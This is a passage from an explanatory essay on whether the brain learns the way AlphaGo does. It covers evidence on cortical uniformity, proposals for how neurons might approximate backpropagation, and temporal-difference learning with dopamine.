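- A common learning rule. Experience would shape the circuits in similar ways throughout the cortex, but the finished circuits could do very different things.
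- A common communication interface. Areas would exchange signals in a shared format, while the circuits, learning rules and computations inside each area could be quite specialised.

Of these, Marblestone thought a common interface the most plausible and a common computation the least. In deep learning, a shared learning rule can produce different computations. Engineers usually train every layer of a network with backpropagation, yet the layers end up computing different things, and so do networks trained on different tasks. If the cortex is like this, we can't infer that two areas have different learning rules just because they perform different computations.

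Yudkowsky's second step requires brain areas to share a learning rule, or something close to it. They don't have to share a computation, since nobody expects the circuits that judge a Go position to do what the circuits for hearing do. A common interface wouldn't be enough, because each area could still learn in its own way, and AlphaGo's success at Go would then be no evidence about how the other areas learn.

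Marblestone agreed with Karnofsky that whether the brain uses a small number of algorithms was an open question, but he warned that "small" might mean 20 rather than one. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, the basal ganglia, the hippocampus and the thalamus (a structure beneath the cortex that relays signals to it and between its areas) might each use their own methods. He would still call 20 or 30 basic processes a small number, because neuroscientists could hope to understand each one, work out how they interact and use the results in AI.

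That standard is sensible for deciding which research to fund, but rather lenient for Yudkowsky's purposes. A program that has found one of 30 processes may have captured something fundamental, which is all he claimed, but it would be far from having the brain's general method.

### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

The best-known experiment on cortical uniformity comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. Signals from the eyes normally reach the primary visual cortex through one part of the thalamus, and signals from the ears reach the primary auditory cortex through another. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes how the team sent visual signals down the auditory route. The researchers operated on ferrets one day after birth, before fibres from the thalamus had grown into the cortex. They cut off the auditory thalamus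 from its usual input and removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure to which many fibres from the eye normally grow. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex through connections the researchers had not altered.

Once the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them stripes at different angles and imaged the exposed cortex, which reflects light slightly differently where it is active. Neurons in a normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer similar angles. Together they form a map, with scattered points around which the preferred angle turns like the vanes of a pinwheel.

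All four rewired ferrets that the team imaged had this kind of map in the auditory cortex. The 42 single neurons recorded there were as selective for angle as 48 neurons in normal visual cortex, and fired about as strongly. The same kind of imaging detected no response to visual patterns in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets.

The connections within the rewired auditory cortex had changed too. When the researchers injected a tracer at one point in the visual cortex, it labelled about 12 separate patches of connected cells. In normal auditory cortex it labelled about four, arranged in a band, and in rewired auditory cortex about 12. Auditory cortex normally maps sound frequency, which varies along a single line. In an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that the rewired cortex instead contained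 a map of the two-dimensional retina.

The rewired cortex was an imperfect copy of the visual cortex. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, against 4.5 in the visual cortex, and its patches of connections were larger and less regular. Sur told MIT News that it had a "less graceful organization". *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* points out that the auditory thalamus, through which the new signals passed, also kept its normal arrangement of cells. Some of these differences may come from the surgery, or from the type of fibre that grew into the auditory thalamus, which differs from the types that mainly supply the visual cortex. Others may come from features of the auditory cortex that no input can change.

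The laboratory also tested whether the ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. It rewired one side of the brain, trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds, and then showed them lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights, although they should have given the one for sounds if activity in the auditory cortex always produced an experience of sound. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though not as well as with normal vision. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, add that destroying the rewired auditory cortex eliminated the response to light but not the response to sound.

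These findings fit well with the idea that at least two sensory areas share a common learning rule. The auditory cortex did not evolve to process images, yet when it received visual input, it developed the responses of a visual area and much of the wiring.

### Did the auditory cortex do anything new?

Makin and Krakauer, neuroscientists at Cambridge and Johns Hopkins, accept the ferret results but reject the usual interpretation. They argue that cortical reorganisation, in which healthy tissue takes on a new function, does not exist. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input and performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal animal, and both changes matter to behaviour. The rewired cortex had a new input and a new map of angles, but no test required the ferrets to tell one angle from another, so there is no evidence that they used the map. (Telling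 coarse stripes from fine ones is a different ability.) To notice a light, an animal might need only a general way of detecting signals, which its auditory cortex already applies to sounds.

The researchers who tested the ferrets' behaviour had also suggested that primary sensory areas may perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations" on their input, whichever sense it comes from.

Makin and Krakauer's argument is strong against a flexible cortex but very weak against a uniform one. If the auditory cortex can handle images because it already does much the same thing with sounds, then it shares a computation with the visual cortex, which is the version of uniformity that Marblestone thought least likely. Makin and Krakauer disagree with Cannell about whether experience can give an area a new function, and they can be right about that even if every sensory area works alike. Their account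 also doesn't explain why the long-range connections in the rewired cortex changed with the input, a sign that experience altered the circuit as well as supplying it with new data.

The more serious limit is that the experiment covered so little of the cortex. In *The atoms of neural computation*, a 2014 essay in *Science*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean asked whether the search for a single cortical circuit was misguided. They discuss the ferrets in a longer companion piece, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*. All of the successful rerouting had been between primary sensory areas, which may well recognise patterns in the same way. The surgery also relied on chemical signals that guide growing fibres, and the visual and auditory pathways share some of these signals. Marcus and his co-authors knew of no published success in sending visual input to an area as different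 as the prefrontal cortex.

Vision and hearing may not be fully separate even in normal ferrets. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports recordings in which some neurons in the auditory cortex responded to light alone and others to both light and sound. Sharma and colleagues saw no such responses in their two normal animals, but their imaging measured large groups of cells and could have missed a few scattered ones.

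Strokes around the time of birth are a harder test for the idea of a universal learner. Cannell argued that brain damage destroys learned skills along with the tissue. But a newborn has learned little and still has much healthy cortex after a stroke, so on his view one might expect other areas to take over. Yet Makin and Krakauer report that recovery is often poor and that most of these children have lifelong difficulties with movement, thinking or other behaviour.

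Language is a partial exception. Some children whose stroke damaged the left side of the brain, which is usually dominant for language, go on to speak normally. Scans show language activity in the matching areas on the right. Those areas are also active during language in healthy people, so the children seem to be relying more on tissue that already had the ability. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any area of the cortex can learn anything. It is weaker evidence against the idea that all areas share a learning rule, because a severe stroke also destroys fibres that connect areas, and an area can't learn from signals it doesn't receive.

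### The visual cortex of blind readers

Blindness changes the input to the visual cortex without any surgery. Brain scans have shown activity in the primary visual cortex of blind people as they read Braille by touch. Supporters of reorganisation took this as a sign that an area deprived of vision had begun to process touch.

Signals from touch may reach the visual cortex in everyone but have little effect in people who can see. When vision is missing, the area may simply become more responsive to these weak signals, so its activity alone does not show that different brain regions process information in the same way.

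An experiment on mice shows how existing connections can be mistaken for one brain region taking over another's work. A mouse has a separate cluster of cortical cells for each whisker. After researchers destroyed the cluster for one whisker, cells in neighbouring clusters responded to that whisker, but they had done so before the damage, and their number had not grown. Their responses became stronger only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers and the mouse had to rely on that one.

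To show that a blind person's visual cortex contributes to reading, researchers therefore have to interfere with that region. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the brain tissue beneath. Makin and Krakauer describe a study in which blind readers made twice as many errors in Braille when the pulses were aimed at the visual cortex as when they were aimed into the air.

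They are suspicious of this result because pulses over the visual cortex impaired reading more than pulses over the area that handles touch and movement in the reading hand, which reading by touch should depend on at least as much. Repeated pulses also affect regions beyond the one under the coil, so the impairment may not have come from the visual cortex. The comparison does make it unlikely that the stimulation merely distracted the readers, since pulses over the hand area should have distracted them too.

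A later study found that pulses over the visual cortex also made it harder for blind people to process the meanings of words. The Braille errors may therefore have had more to do with language than with touch. If so, the visual cortex would have moved even further from its usual job, which would strengthen the case for a universal learner. Makin and Krakauer regard the causal evidence as inconclusive and think the original account of blind readers has not held up. On the evidence they give, that is a fair judgement of the claim that visual cortex becomes touch cortex, but the claim about language remains unsettled.

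Cannell also cited blind people who navigate by listening to echoes, apparently with the help of their visual cortex, and a device that lets blind people perceive simple images through the tongue. He called these cases and the ferrets together "decisive" against innate modules in the cortex, which is too strong. They suggest that some areas can work with information from more than one sense, which is evidence against the view that each area is wired for a single sense. They don't show that an area that normally handles space could learn grammar or planning instead.

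### How the areas differ

Cortical areas are broadly alike, but anatomists have found many differences between them. The companion to the *Science* essay lists many of these, mostly between the primary sensory areas and areas at the front of the brain. Some involve interneurons, which are neurons that act on their neighbours, usually by quietening them, and spines, which are the tiny knobs on a neuron where most of its incoming synapses sit.

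| Feature | Primary sensory areas | Frontal and motor areas |
|---|---|---|
| Most common type of interneuron | About 75% contain the protein parvalbumin (visual cortex) | About 45% contain the protein calretinin (prefrontal cortex) |
| Spines on the main excitatory neurons | Relatively few (visual cortex) | Up to 23 times as many (prefrontal cortex) |
| Prominent local connections | Upwards, from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 | Downwards, from layer 2 to layer 5 (motor cortex) |
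| Connections among neighbouring neurons | Less likely | Substantially more likely (frontal cortex) |
| Effect of repeated signals on excitatory synapses | Mostly a brief weakening | A brief strengthening at some synapses (frontal cortex) |

Gene activity also varies across the cortex. One review lists 65 genes that are more active in particular regions, and neighboring areas have more similar patterns of gene activity than distant ones. This gradual change suggests that the areas are more like variations on a common design than separate designs. Marblestone compared them to a hand and a foot, which grow from related genetic programs but still differ meaningfully.

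Marcus and colleagues suggest that neurons could have much the same overall shapes and positions throughout the cortex, while molecular tags that vary between areas determine which neurons form synapses with each other. Two areas would then look alike under a microscope but compute different things. Their provisional list of ten basic computations includes recognising patterns, holding information in mind, putting events in order and tying a value to a variable, as when working out who did what to whom in a sentence.

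They assign some of these computations to particular brain regions, such as working memory to the prefrontal cortex. Their list is meant to emphasise variety, but it describes two of the ten computations, routing information and adjusting the strength of signals, as common across many cortical areas.

How much these differences matter depends on the kind of uniformity in question. They are good but not conclusive evidence against the idea that all regions perform a common computation. A neuron with 23 times as many spines can combine far more inputs. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex stay active after a stimulus has gone, and dense connections among neighbouring neurons could sustain that activity. But some differences may be only a matter of scale, just as engineers vary the size of a network's layers and the density of their connections without changing the basic operation of the artificial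 neurons.

The evidence against a common learning rule is much weaker, because hardly any of these measurements concern lasting changes with experience. The strengthening and weakening in the table are brief effects of recent activity, not learning. Marcus and colleagues propose that learning rules vary between areas, but they offer this as a hypothesis. Marblestone also pointed out in 2016 that nobody had yet mapped synaptic connections in detail across several areas of the cortex, so both sides were arguing from coarse anatomy.

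### Beyond the cortex

A Go player's brain also has structures outside the cortex, and their circuits differ from cortical circuits far more than cortical areas differ from one another. In the cortex, signals travel in loops, since neurons send output back to their neighbours and later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Cannell describes the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and is especially important for movement, as a simpler circuit in which local signals travel in only one direction.

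All vertebrates have basal ganglia, including those with nothing like a human cortex. Cannell thinks that besides selecting actions and learning from reward, the basal ganglia act like a computer's central processor, controlling which parts of the cortex can pass information to which others. They would do this by gating, which means letting a signal through or blocking it without changing its content. Marblestone assigns long-range routing mainly to the thalamus. The two accounts may be compatible, because the basal ganglia, thalamus and cortex form connected loops, but the division of labour between these regions is still unsettled.

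Theorists disagree most about the hippocampus, where replay occurs in rats. Hawkins regards it as simply the top level of the cortical hierarchy, which would mean it works in the same general way as the rest of the hierarchy. Marblestone reports no consensus on this. Many neuroscientists think the hippocampus has its own method, suited to recording single events quickly.

None of this refutes cortical uniformity, which is a hypothesis only about the cortex, but it does weaken the conclusions Yudkowsky can draw from that hypothesis. If skill at Go depends on the cortex working with the basal ganglia and the hippocampus, then the cortex's learning rule accounts for only part of the skill, even if that rule is perfectly general. AlphaGo also combines several parts, but it may not divide the work among them as a brain does.

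### A uniform cortex could still learn in its own way

Even if the whole cortex used a single learning rule, neuroscientists would still have to find out which one. Cannell notes that many different learning algorithms, when trained on suitable sensory data, reproduce features and connections found in the cortex. He calls this a "computational proof" of the one-algorithm hypothesis. But here too the match may only reflect the data, and the cortex could be using any of these algorithms, or several of them in different areas.

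Deep learning's success makes a general-purpose cortex more believable, but it doesn't show which learning rule the cortex uses. Cannell thought backpropagation was biologically implausible and preferred a related method called target propagation. His critic was even more wary, and complained that whenever an AI technique becomes fashionable, someone claims the brain works that way, until the fashion changes.

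Even if the cortex varies, deep learning could still be converging on the way animals learn. Marblestone doubted that the cortex is uniform, but when he wrote to Karnofsky he was working on a proposal that the brain has a powerful, general learning rule equivalent to backpropagation, and that its circuits vary because it trains them towards different goals. If that is right, two areas could differ in their cells, wiring and computations and still both learn much as AlphaGo's networks do. Anatomy alone cannot show whether they do. Neuroscientists also have to find out how the brain determines how much a synapse deep inside it contributed to the success or failure of the animal's actions.

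## Does the brain learn by anything like backpropagation?

AlphaGo's networks solve the credit assignment problem with backpropagation. For each weight, backpropagation calculates how much a slight change in that weight would change the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. This is the weight's gradient, which shows which way to move the weight to lower the loss.

### How an error travels back through a network

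The smallest network that shows the difficulty has an input, one hidden neuron and one output neuron, connected in a chain by two weights. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, and each neuron's activity is its input times the incoming weight. The hidden neuron's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

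Backpropagation starts at the output, where the error signal is the output minus the target, or −1. A weight's gradient is the error signal of the neuron it leads to multiplied by the activity of the neuron it comes from. For the second weight, this is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The hidden neuron has no target, so backpropagation calculates its error signal by multiplying the output's error signal by the second weight, which gives −1 × 2 = −2. The first weight's gradient is therefore −2 × 1 = −2.

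Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 2 to 2.05. The output rises from 1 to 1.435.

In a larger network, a neuron sends its output to many others, and its response to its input usually follows a curve. Two formulas cover this case. The first passes the error back by one layer, and the second changes a weight:

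δⱼ = f′ⱼ · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

Δwⱼᵢ = −η · δⱼ · xᵢ

- δⱼ is the error signal of neuron j.
- wₖⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, and Σₖ adds up the products for all the neurons in that layer.
- f′ⱼ is the slope of neuron j's response, meaning how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. In the chain it is always 1.
- xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, which feeds into neuron j, and η is the learning rate.

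The term wₖⱼ is the problem for a brain. Suppose the second weight in the chain were −2 instead of 2. The output would be −1, the error −3 and the gradient of the first weight +6, so the first weight should fall instead of rising. But at the first synapse, the input would still be 1 and the hidden neuron's activity still 0.5. The right correction depends on the strength of another synapse further along, and a biological synapse has no evident access to that.

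A brain could learn without this information by broadcasting one signal to all its synapses, as it may do with dopamine. After a success, every recently active synapse would grow stronger. But a success depends on very many synapses at once, so a single signal carries little information about any one of them. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett says this kind of learning works but is inefficient for that reason.

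### Why neuroscientists doubted that brains could do this

Backpropagation became widely known in 1986 through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Neuroscientists soon objected that real neurons could not carry it out. Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after his work on DNA, was one of them. The critics had four main objections.

- Symmetric feedback. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so errors would need a second set of connections going back. Their strengths would have to match the forward ones and keep matching as learning changes them.
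- Signed errors. The error in the chain was −1, but no neuron can fire at a negative rate.
- Separate phases. A program runs the network forwards, stores the activity and then runs the errors backwards. The brain receives new input all the time, with no evident pause for a backward pass.
- Spikes. The formula needs the slope of a smooth response, whereas neurons communicate in spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing pulses.

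Spikes are probably the least serious obstacle. A neuron's firing rate can vary smoothly even though a single spike can't, and most proposed models use rates. The other three obstacles have taken more ingenuity to address.

### Random feedback

Symmetry between forward and feedback connections matters less than researchers had assumed. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through connections with random strengths, and the networks still learned.

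The chain shows how this is possible. Suppose the error travels back through a fixed weight of −1, although the second weight is 2. The hidden neuron's error signal is now +1 instead of −2, so the first weight falls when it should rise, and the output gets worse. Eventually the first weight becomes negative, and so does the hidden neuron's activity. The correction to the second weight depends on that activity, so the second weight now falls until it is negative too. It then has the same sign as the feedback weight, so the corrections to the first weight go in the right direction. If the steps are small, the output drops from 1 to about −1.7 before climbing to 2, and the first weight ends at about −2.4 and the second at about −0.8.

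Researchers call this method feedback alignment because the forward weights come to align with the feedback weights. It works well in shallow networks, but according to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, it performs worse as networks get deeper. Rescaling each layer's outputs brought its performance close to that of backpropagation in some designs, but this required extra calculations that are also hard to attribute to neurons. AlphaGo's first policy network had 13 layers, so a method that performs worse in deeper networks would not explain well how a brain could do what AlphaGo does.

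*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) lists other solutions in which the feedback weights are also learned. In one, the forward and backward synapses between two neurons always change by the same amount, and both slowly decay. If the two start at 2 and −1 and lose 1% at each step, the gap between them shrinks from 3 to about 0.15 after 300 steps, regardless of what they have learned. This is plausible for a single pair of neurons because both synapses depend on the activity of the same two cells, but it requires the cells to have connections in both directions. Another method uses the random noise in neurons' activity to train the feedback weights. These methods show only that a brain could keep its feedback roughly symmetric.

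### Prediction errors and dendrites

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception. In this theory, each area of the cortex predicts the activity of another, and error neurons signal the difference between the predicted and actual activity. Activity throughout the network shifts until the errors are as small as possible, and each synapse then changes according to the error and activity next to it. As Max and colleagues explain, once the activity has settled, errors spread through such a network in the same pattern as backpropagation. But the resulting weight changes match those of backpropagation exactly only if the network calculates them from its activity before it settled.

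Predictive coding has some physiological support. Neurons in people, monkeys, mice and birds respond to a mismatch between what the animal expected and what it got, and experiments suggest that cells in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex encode such errors. It is less clear how far this supports the full theory. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and program managers, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) call the direct evidence for predictive coding "still contested". The classical version also needs symmetric weights, time for the network to settle and an error neuron for each neuron that makes predictions.

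Other theorists place the error inside the neuron. The pyramidal cell, the cortex's main excitatory neuron, receives input through short dendrites around its cell body and a long apical dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the cortex. Sensory input arrives mainly near the cell body, and feedback from higher areas arrives mainly at the far end of the apical dendrite. A cell could therefore receive its ordinary input and a teaching signal at the same time without mixing them, which would remove the need for separate phases. In two leading models, nearby inhibitory cells cancel the feedback that the cell would get if there were no error, and the feedback that remains at the apical dendrite is the error signal.

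Max and colleagues doubt that the cancellation can be good enough, because it requires inhibitory cells to copy the activity of pyramidal cells exactly. Their own model has separate streams of error neurons and ordinary neurons that are only loosely paired. They had each model imitate a randomly wired "teacher" network with the same number of areas. The two dendritic models did poorly once errors had to cross more than two areas, while the model with error neurons did as well as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. Max and colleagues were comparing their own model with its competitors, but they did trace one dendritic model's failure to imperfect cancellation, which produced the wrong errors.

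Their own model is not a complete answer either. For the simulations, they set the feedback weights to a noisy copy of the forward weights instead of having the network learn them, and they let error neurons take negative values. The tasks were also small. With five areas, even ordinary backpropagation could not fully learn to imitate the teacher.

### Errors as differences in activity

*Backpropagation and the brain*, a 2020 review by Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues, proposes more generally that feedback in the cortex changes the activity of neurons, and that differences in that activity approximate the error signals of backpropagation. This summary of the review follows Abel and Ullman (2026), *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*.

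Suppose the hidden neuron in the chain fires at 0.5 on its own, and feedback about the target raises its rate to 0.7. The difference of +0.2 means the synapses onto the neuron should strengthen. If feedback instead lowered the rate to 0.3, the difference would be −0.2 and the synapses should weaken. All three firing rates are positive, so the objection about signed errors no longer applies, at least to the individual neuron.

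But the synapse needs access to both levels of activity. Either they occur one after the other, which brings back a milder form of the separate phases, or they occur at the same time in different parts of the cell. The proposal also fits many learning rules, some of which change synapses differently from backpropagation. Evidence that neurons learn from differences in activity would therefore support all of these rules, not backpropagation in particular.

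One theory, set out in articles on the website Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, is that the brain learns from changes in firing over time. The cortex sends a prediction to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, and the actual input arrives afterward. The resulting change in firing drives learning at each synapse, so no cell has to signal the error explicitly. One of the articles claims that only this framework fully accounts for both the circuits and the chemistry, and reports that simulations with spiking neurons learned a wide range of tasks. Those simulations help answer the objection about spikes. The claim that this is the only candidate is harder to accept, because other groups also base their models on recordings from real cells.

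### Activity that settles before the weights change

In most of this work, researchers treat backpropagation as the ideal and ask how closely a brain could approximate it. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the brain does something different and better, which they call prospective configuration. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and this changes the activity the next time the network runs. In prospective configuration, the activity first settles into the pattern that would give the right output, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent.

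They illustrate this with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. In a simple network, the sight activates a hidden neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, with every weight and activity equal to 1. Only the prediction of sound is wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound to 0.9. It also lowers the weight from the sight to the hidden neuron to 0.9, and both predictions depend on that weight. The prediction of sound falls from 1 to 0.81, as it should, but the prediction of smell, which was correct, also falls to 0.90.

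In prospective configuration, the network first holds the outputs at what the bear experienced, 0 for sound and 1 for smell. The hidden neuron then settles at 2/3, the level that minimises the total squared mismatch across the network. At that level the predicted smell is too low, and this new error strengthens the weight to the smell. With a learning rate that again brings the predicted sound down to 0.81, the predicted smell falls only to 0.97.

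In simulations, this advantage grew with depth. Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer network that classified images. It also did better when the network learned from one example at a time, alternated between two tasks or had few examples. Animals face these conditions, but AlphaGo did not, because it could average over large batches of positions.

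The theory also fits a puzzling result from an experiment in which people moved a stick while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, the "blue" push sometimes came with the red background, and this changed how people moved on the next blue trial. Song and colleagues' small network reproduced the effect because the push reactivated the hidden neuron for the blue context. The same network trained with backpropagation could not, because that neuron was silent when the background was red, and the second formula leaves a weight unchanged when the activity feeding into it is zero.

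This is good evidence against backpropagation in small networks that pass signals in one direction, but weaker evidence against backpropagation in general. A network with internal loops might learn through backpropagation to work out the context from the push, much as Jensen and colleagues' maze network found its way back to a reward without changing its weights. Prospective configuration also has drawbacks. Settling takes many steps on a computer, and the version Song and colleagues tested has symmetric forward and backward weights.

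Backpropagation and prospective configuration also overlap. If the weights change continuously while the activity settles, the changes match backpropagation at first and prospective configuration later.

Song and colleagues note that their theory is closely related to target propagation, in which each layer receives a target for its activity instead of an error. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*, a conference poster by de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025), argues for a theory of this kind, in which neurons learn to need less feedback to reach the desired activity. A related preprint, *Hierarchical Target Learning in the Mammalian Neocortex*, adds experiments on pyramidal cells from the mouse prefrontal cortex, where input to the apical dendrite guided changes at synapses near the cell body. This supports the idea that apical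 dendrites carry teaching signals, but it doesn't by itself show whether those signals are targets or errors, because both kinds of model send them to the apical dendrites.

### Mice that turned a pattern with chosen neurons

*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether the brain sends error signals tailored to individual neurons. Nobody knows how much any one neuron contributes to a skill such as playing the piano, so nobody can say what its error signal should be. Harnett's laboratory avoided this problem by choosing which neurons affected the outcome of the task. The team first posted the preprint in 2023, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

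The researchers held each mouse's head still under a microscope that measured the activity of pyramidal cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. They chose eight or ten cells and randomly split them into two groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards horizontal, and activity in the other turned it away. If the pattern reached horizontal within 28 seconds, the mouse got sugar water.

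At first, the mice would have succeeded by chance on about half the trials. The six mice averaged 63% success over the first eight days and 80% over the next six days. They improved mainly by reducing the activity of the cells that turned the pattern the wrong way.

Meanwhile, the team compared the signal in each cell's apical dendrite with the signal near its cell body. Because the two usually rise together, they measured how much larger or smaller the dendrite's signal was than the cell body's activity would predict. This difference moved in opposite directions in the two groups, whereas a single error signal broadcast across the brain should have moved it the same way in both. The dendritic signal was relatively stronger in the helpful cells when the pattern was approaching the target, and in the unhelpful cells when the pattern was moving away.

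The average gap between the groups was only about 0.15 standard deviations, but the pattern appeared in all six mice. It also held among cells whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. A simple classifier using dendritic signals from before the outcome could tell successful from unsuccessful trials 57% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

To test whether the signals mattered for learning, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on apical dendrites. The difference between the groups vanished, and the mice did not improve significantly. However, the light also cut the activity of the cell bodies to roughly a fifth. Although the team recalibrated the task so that the mice could still succeed, this low activity may have prevented learning, rather than the loss of the teaching signals.

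Harnett told the McGovern Institute that this is the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. There is strong evidence that the signals differ between neurons according to their role, which a dopamine-like broadcast cannot explain. The evidence for backpropagation is much weaker. Francioni and colleagues report that the signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not its size, and that the results could also fit target propagation. They haven't established where the signals come from, or whether the signals change synapses or only influence activity at the time.

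The task also left out the hardest part of credit assignment. The chosen cells controlled the screen directly, so they resemble the output neuron in the chain more than the hidden one. Backpropagation's distinctive step is to pass an error from one layer to the layer before it, and nobody has yet observed the cortex doing that. The brain still had to identify the eight or ten cells that mattered without knowing them in advance, and it may have used correlation as a guide. Cells that didn't influence the screen but whose activity correlated with one of the groups showed the same dendritic pattern as that group.

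### Teaching signals that arrive late

Feedback often reaches the brain some time after the activity that caused it, when the neurons are already responding to something else. The usual explanation of how the brain still learns from it is that a synapse keeps a chemical record of its recent activity, called an eligibility trace, which a later signal can turn into a lasting change. An ordinary trace starts to fade at once, so the most recent activity has the largest effect, even when the feedback concerns something earlier.

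*Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trace made by a series of chemical reactions, each feeding the next. Its strength peaks after a delay that depends on the speed of the reactions, and more reactions make the peak narrower. In the paper's simulations, a network saw a new image every 200 milliseconds. With ordinary traces, it could learn to recognise handwritten digits when feedback came two seconds late, but not four. With the longer series of reactions, accuracy stayed high at delays of up to ten seconds, or 50 images. The new traces worked less well on more complex tasks. On a simplified version of the video game *Space Invaders*, they achieved at best half the score that perfect memory gave.

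Traces of this kind could revive the idea that chemical messengers carry credit back along the forward connection itself, which researchers had mostly dismissed as too slow. Some messengers do travel backwards along a neuron's output fibre, but at about 1.3 thousandths of a millimetre per second, they would take around two minutes to cover a typical distance between connected cells in the cortex. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues report that their traces can handle such delays, even when these add up from layer to layer. However, they calculated the error signals directly, so their results concern how a synapse could use a late signal and leave open how the brain would produce one.

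Delays also build up inside the network. Slow neurons help hold information in mind, but each layer of them adds a lag, so errors reach the early layers out of step with the activity they should correct. Zucchet, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching signal synchronization in deep neural networks with prospective neurons*, show that neurons can make up for the lag if they respond to how fast their input is changing as well as to its current level. In simulations, networks of such neurons learned as well as networks with no delays. Real neurons could approximate this through adaptation, the tendency to respond less to input that stays the same. Networks with this imperfect approximation still learned better than networks of ordinary slow neurons.

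### Neurons that only excite or only inhibit

A weight in an artificial network can be positive or negative and can change sign during training. Real neurons mostly obey Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. Galloni and Milstein argue that existing brain-inspired learning methods are less biologically plausible because they leave out this division.

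Abel and Ullman's model satisfies this constraint by replacing each hidden neuron with a small circuit that has two outputs, one for positive values and one for negative. Similarly, some cells in the retina respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The model's feedback also runs through pairs of channels, one that strengthens a synapse and one that weakens it, so the net change is the learning rate × the input × (strengthening signal − weakening signal). In the chain, an error of −1 would become a signal of 1 in the strengthening channel and 0 in the weakening one.

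Abel and Ullman prove that this reproduces the weight changes of backpropagation exactly, provided the forward and feedback weights match. Their learning rule changes both sets of weights equally, so weights that match at the start continue to match. The model also did substantially better than comparable ordinary networks on a standard set of small images. The model is a convincing answer to the objection about signed errors. Its weak point is the assumption that the weights match at the start, because a growing brain would have to arrange that somehow.

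### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton spent decades looking for a way the brain might carry out backpropagation or something close to it. In 2022 he proposed a learning method that has no backward pass, partly as a more realistic model of the cortex. By 2023 he had come to suspect that backpropagation might be a better learning rule than the brain's. His reason was that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have far fewer connections than a brain has synapses, yet hold far more general knowledge than any one person.

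If he is right, engineers and evolution did not arrive at the same rule, and Yudkowsky's fourth step fails for the part of AlphaGo that does the learning. But the comparison leaves out how much each learner has to learn from. Hinton told Maclean's that the brain has a thousand trillion synapses, which would give a person who lives to 80 about 400,000 synapses for every second of life. A language model usually trains on many more words than it has weights, so its learning rule has to store a lot of information in each connection. The brain's rule has to get as much as possible out of each experience, and Song and colleagues' simulations suggest that backpropagation is not the best rule for that. Hinton's comparison therefore supports the view that the two rules differ, but it doesn't show that the brain would learn better with backpropagation.

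## Is dopamine the error signal of reinforcement learning?

A signal that goes to many synapses at once can indicate whether things are going better or worse than expected, but not how each synapse should change. Many reinforcement-learning programs calculate a number that indicates this, and since the 1990s neuroscientists have suspected that dopamine neurons in the midbrain do much the same. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the resemblance probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They think researchers will soon either significantly improve the theory behind it or abandon it.

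### An error at every step

A learner that predicts rewards could wait until the end of an episode and then compare its predictions with what it got, but it would have to remember every prediction until then. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced a way around this in the early 1980s. Their method, temporal-difference learning or TD learning, compares each prediction with the next one:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

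- V(now) is the value (the expected future reward) of the current situation.
- V(next) is the value of the situation that follows.
- r is the reward that arrives in between.
- γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they come.

The result, δ, is the TD error, which neuroscientists usually call the reward prediction error. The learner changes V(now) by a fraction of δ, so each prediction moves towards the next one, which is based on slightly more information.

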